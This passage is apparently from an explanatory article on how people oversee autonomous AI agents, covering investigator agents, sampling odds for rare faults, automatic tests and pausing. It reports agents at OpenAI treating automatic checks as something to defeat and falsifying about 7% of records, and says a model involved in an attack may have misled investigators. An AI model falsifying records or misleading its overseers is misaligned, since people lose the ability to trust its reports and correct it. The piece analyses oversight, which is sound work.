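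These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had that much time. According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full investigation of such an incident would still take weeks or months.

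Reading a random sample is one alternative, and it works well for common faults. If 1% of a system's changes are bad, someone who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). But if only one change in 10,000 is dangerous, the same reader has a 3% chance of seeing it. Someone who closely read a tenth of Bun's new code could expect to find about two of the 19 regressions.

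Automatic tests can check everything, but only for the faults their writers thought of, and only if the system doesn't interfere with them. Sumner's tests existed before the translation began, and he made sure that Claude had not skipped any. At OpenAI, the agents treated the automatic check as something to defeat. Agents had falsified entries in around 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsified entries they found were small trials, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. A checker therefore needs at least one record that the agents can't change.

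People can also pause the agents. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and will automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. In July, the agents sent an average of about 280 messages every half hour, so they could still do a lot before anyone looked. A pause then gives people as long as they need to understand what happened, but the project loses the speed that made the agents attractive.
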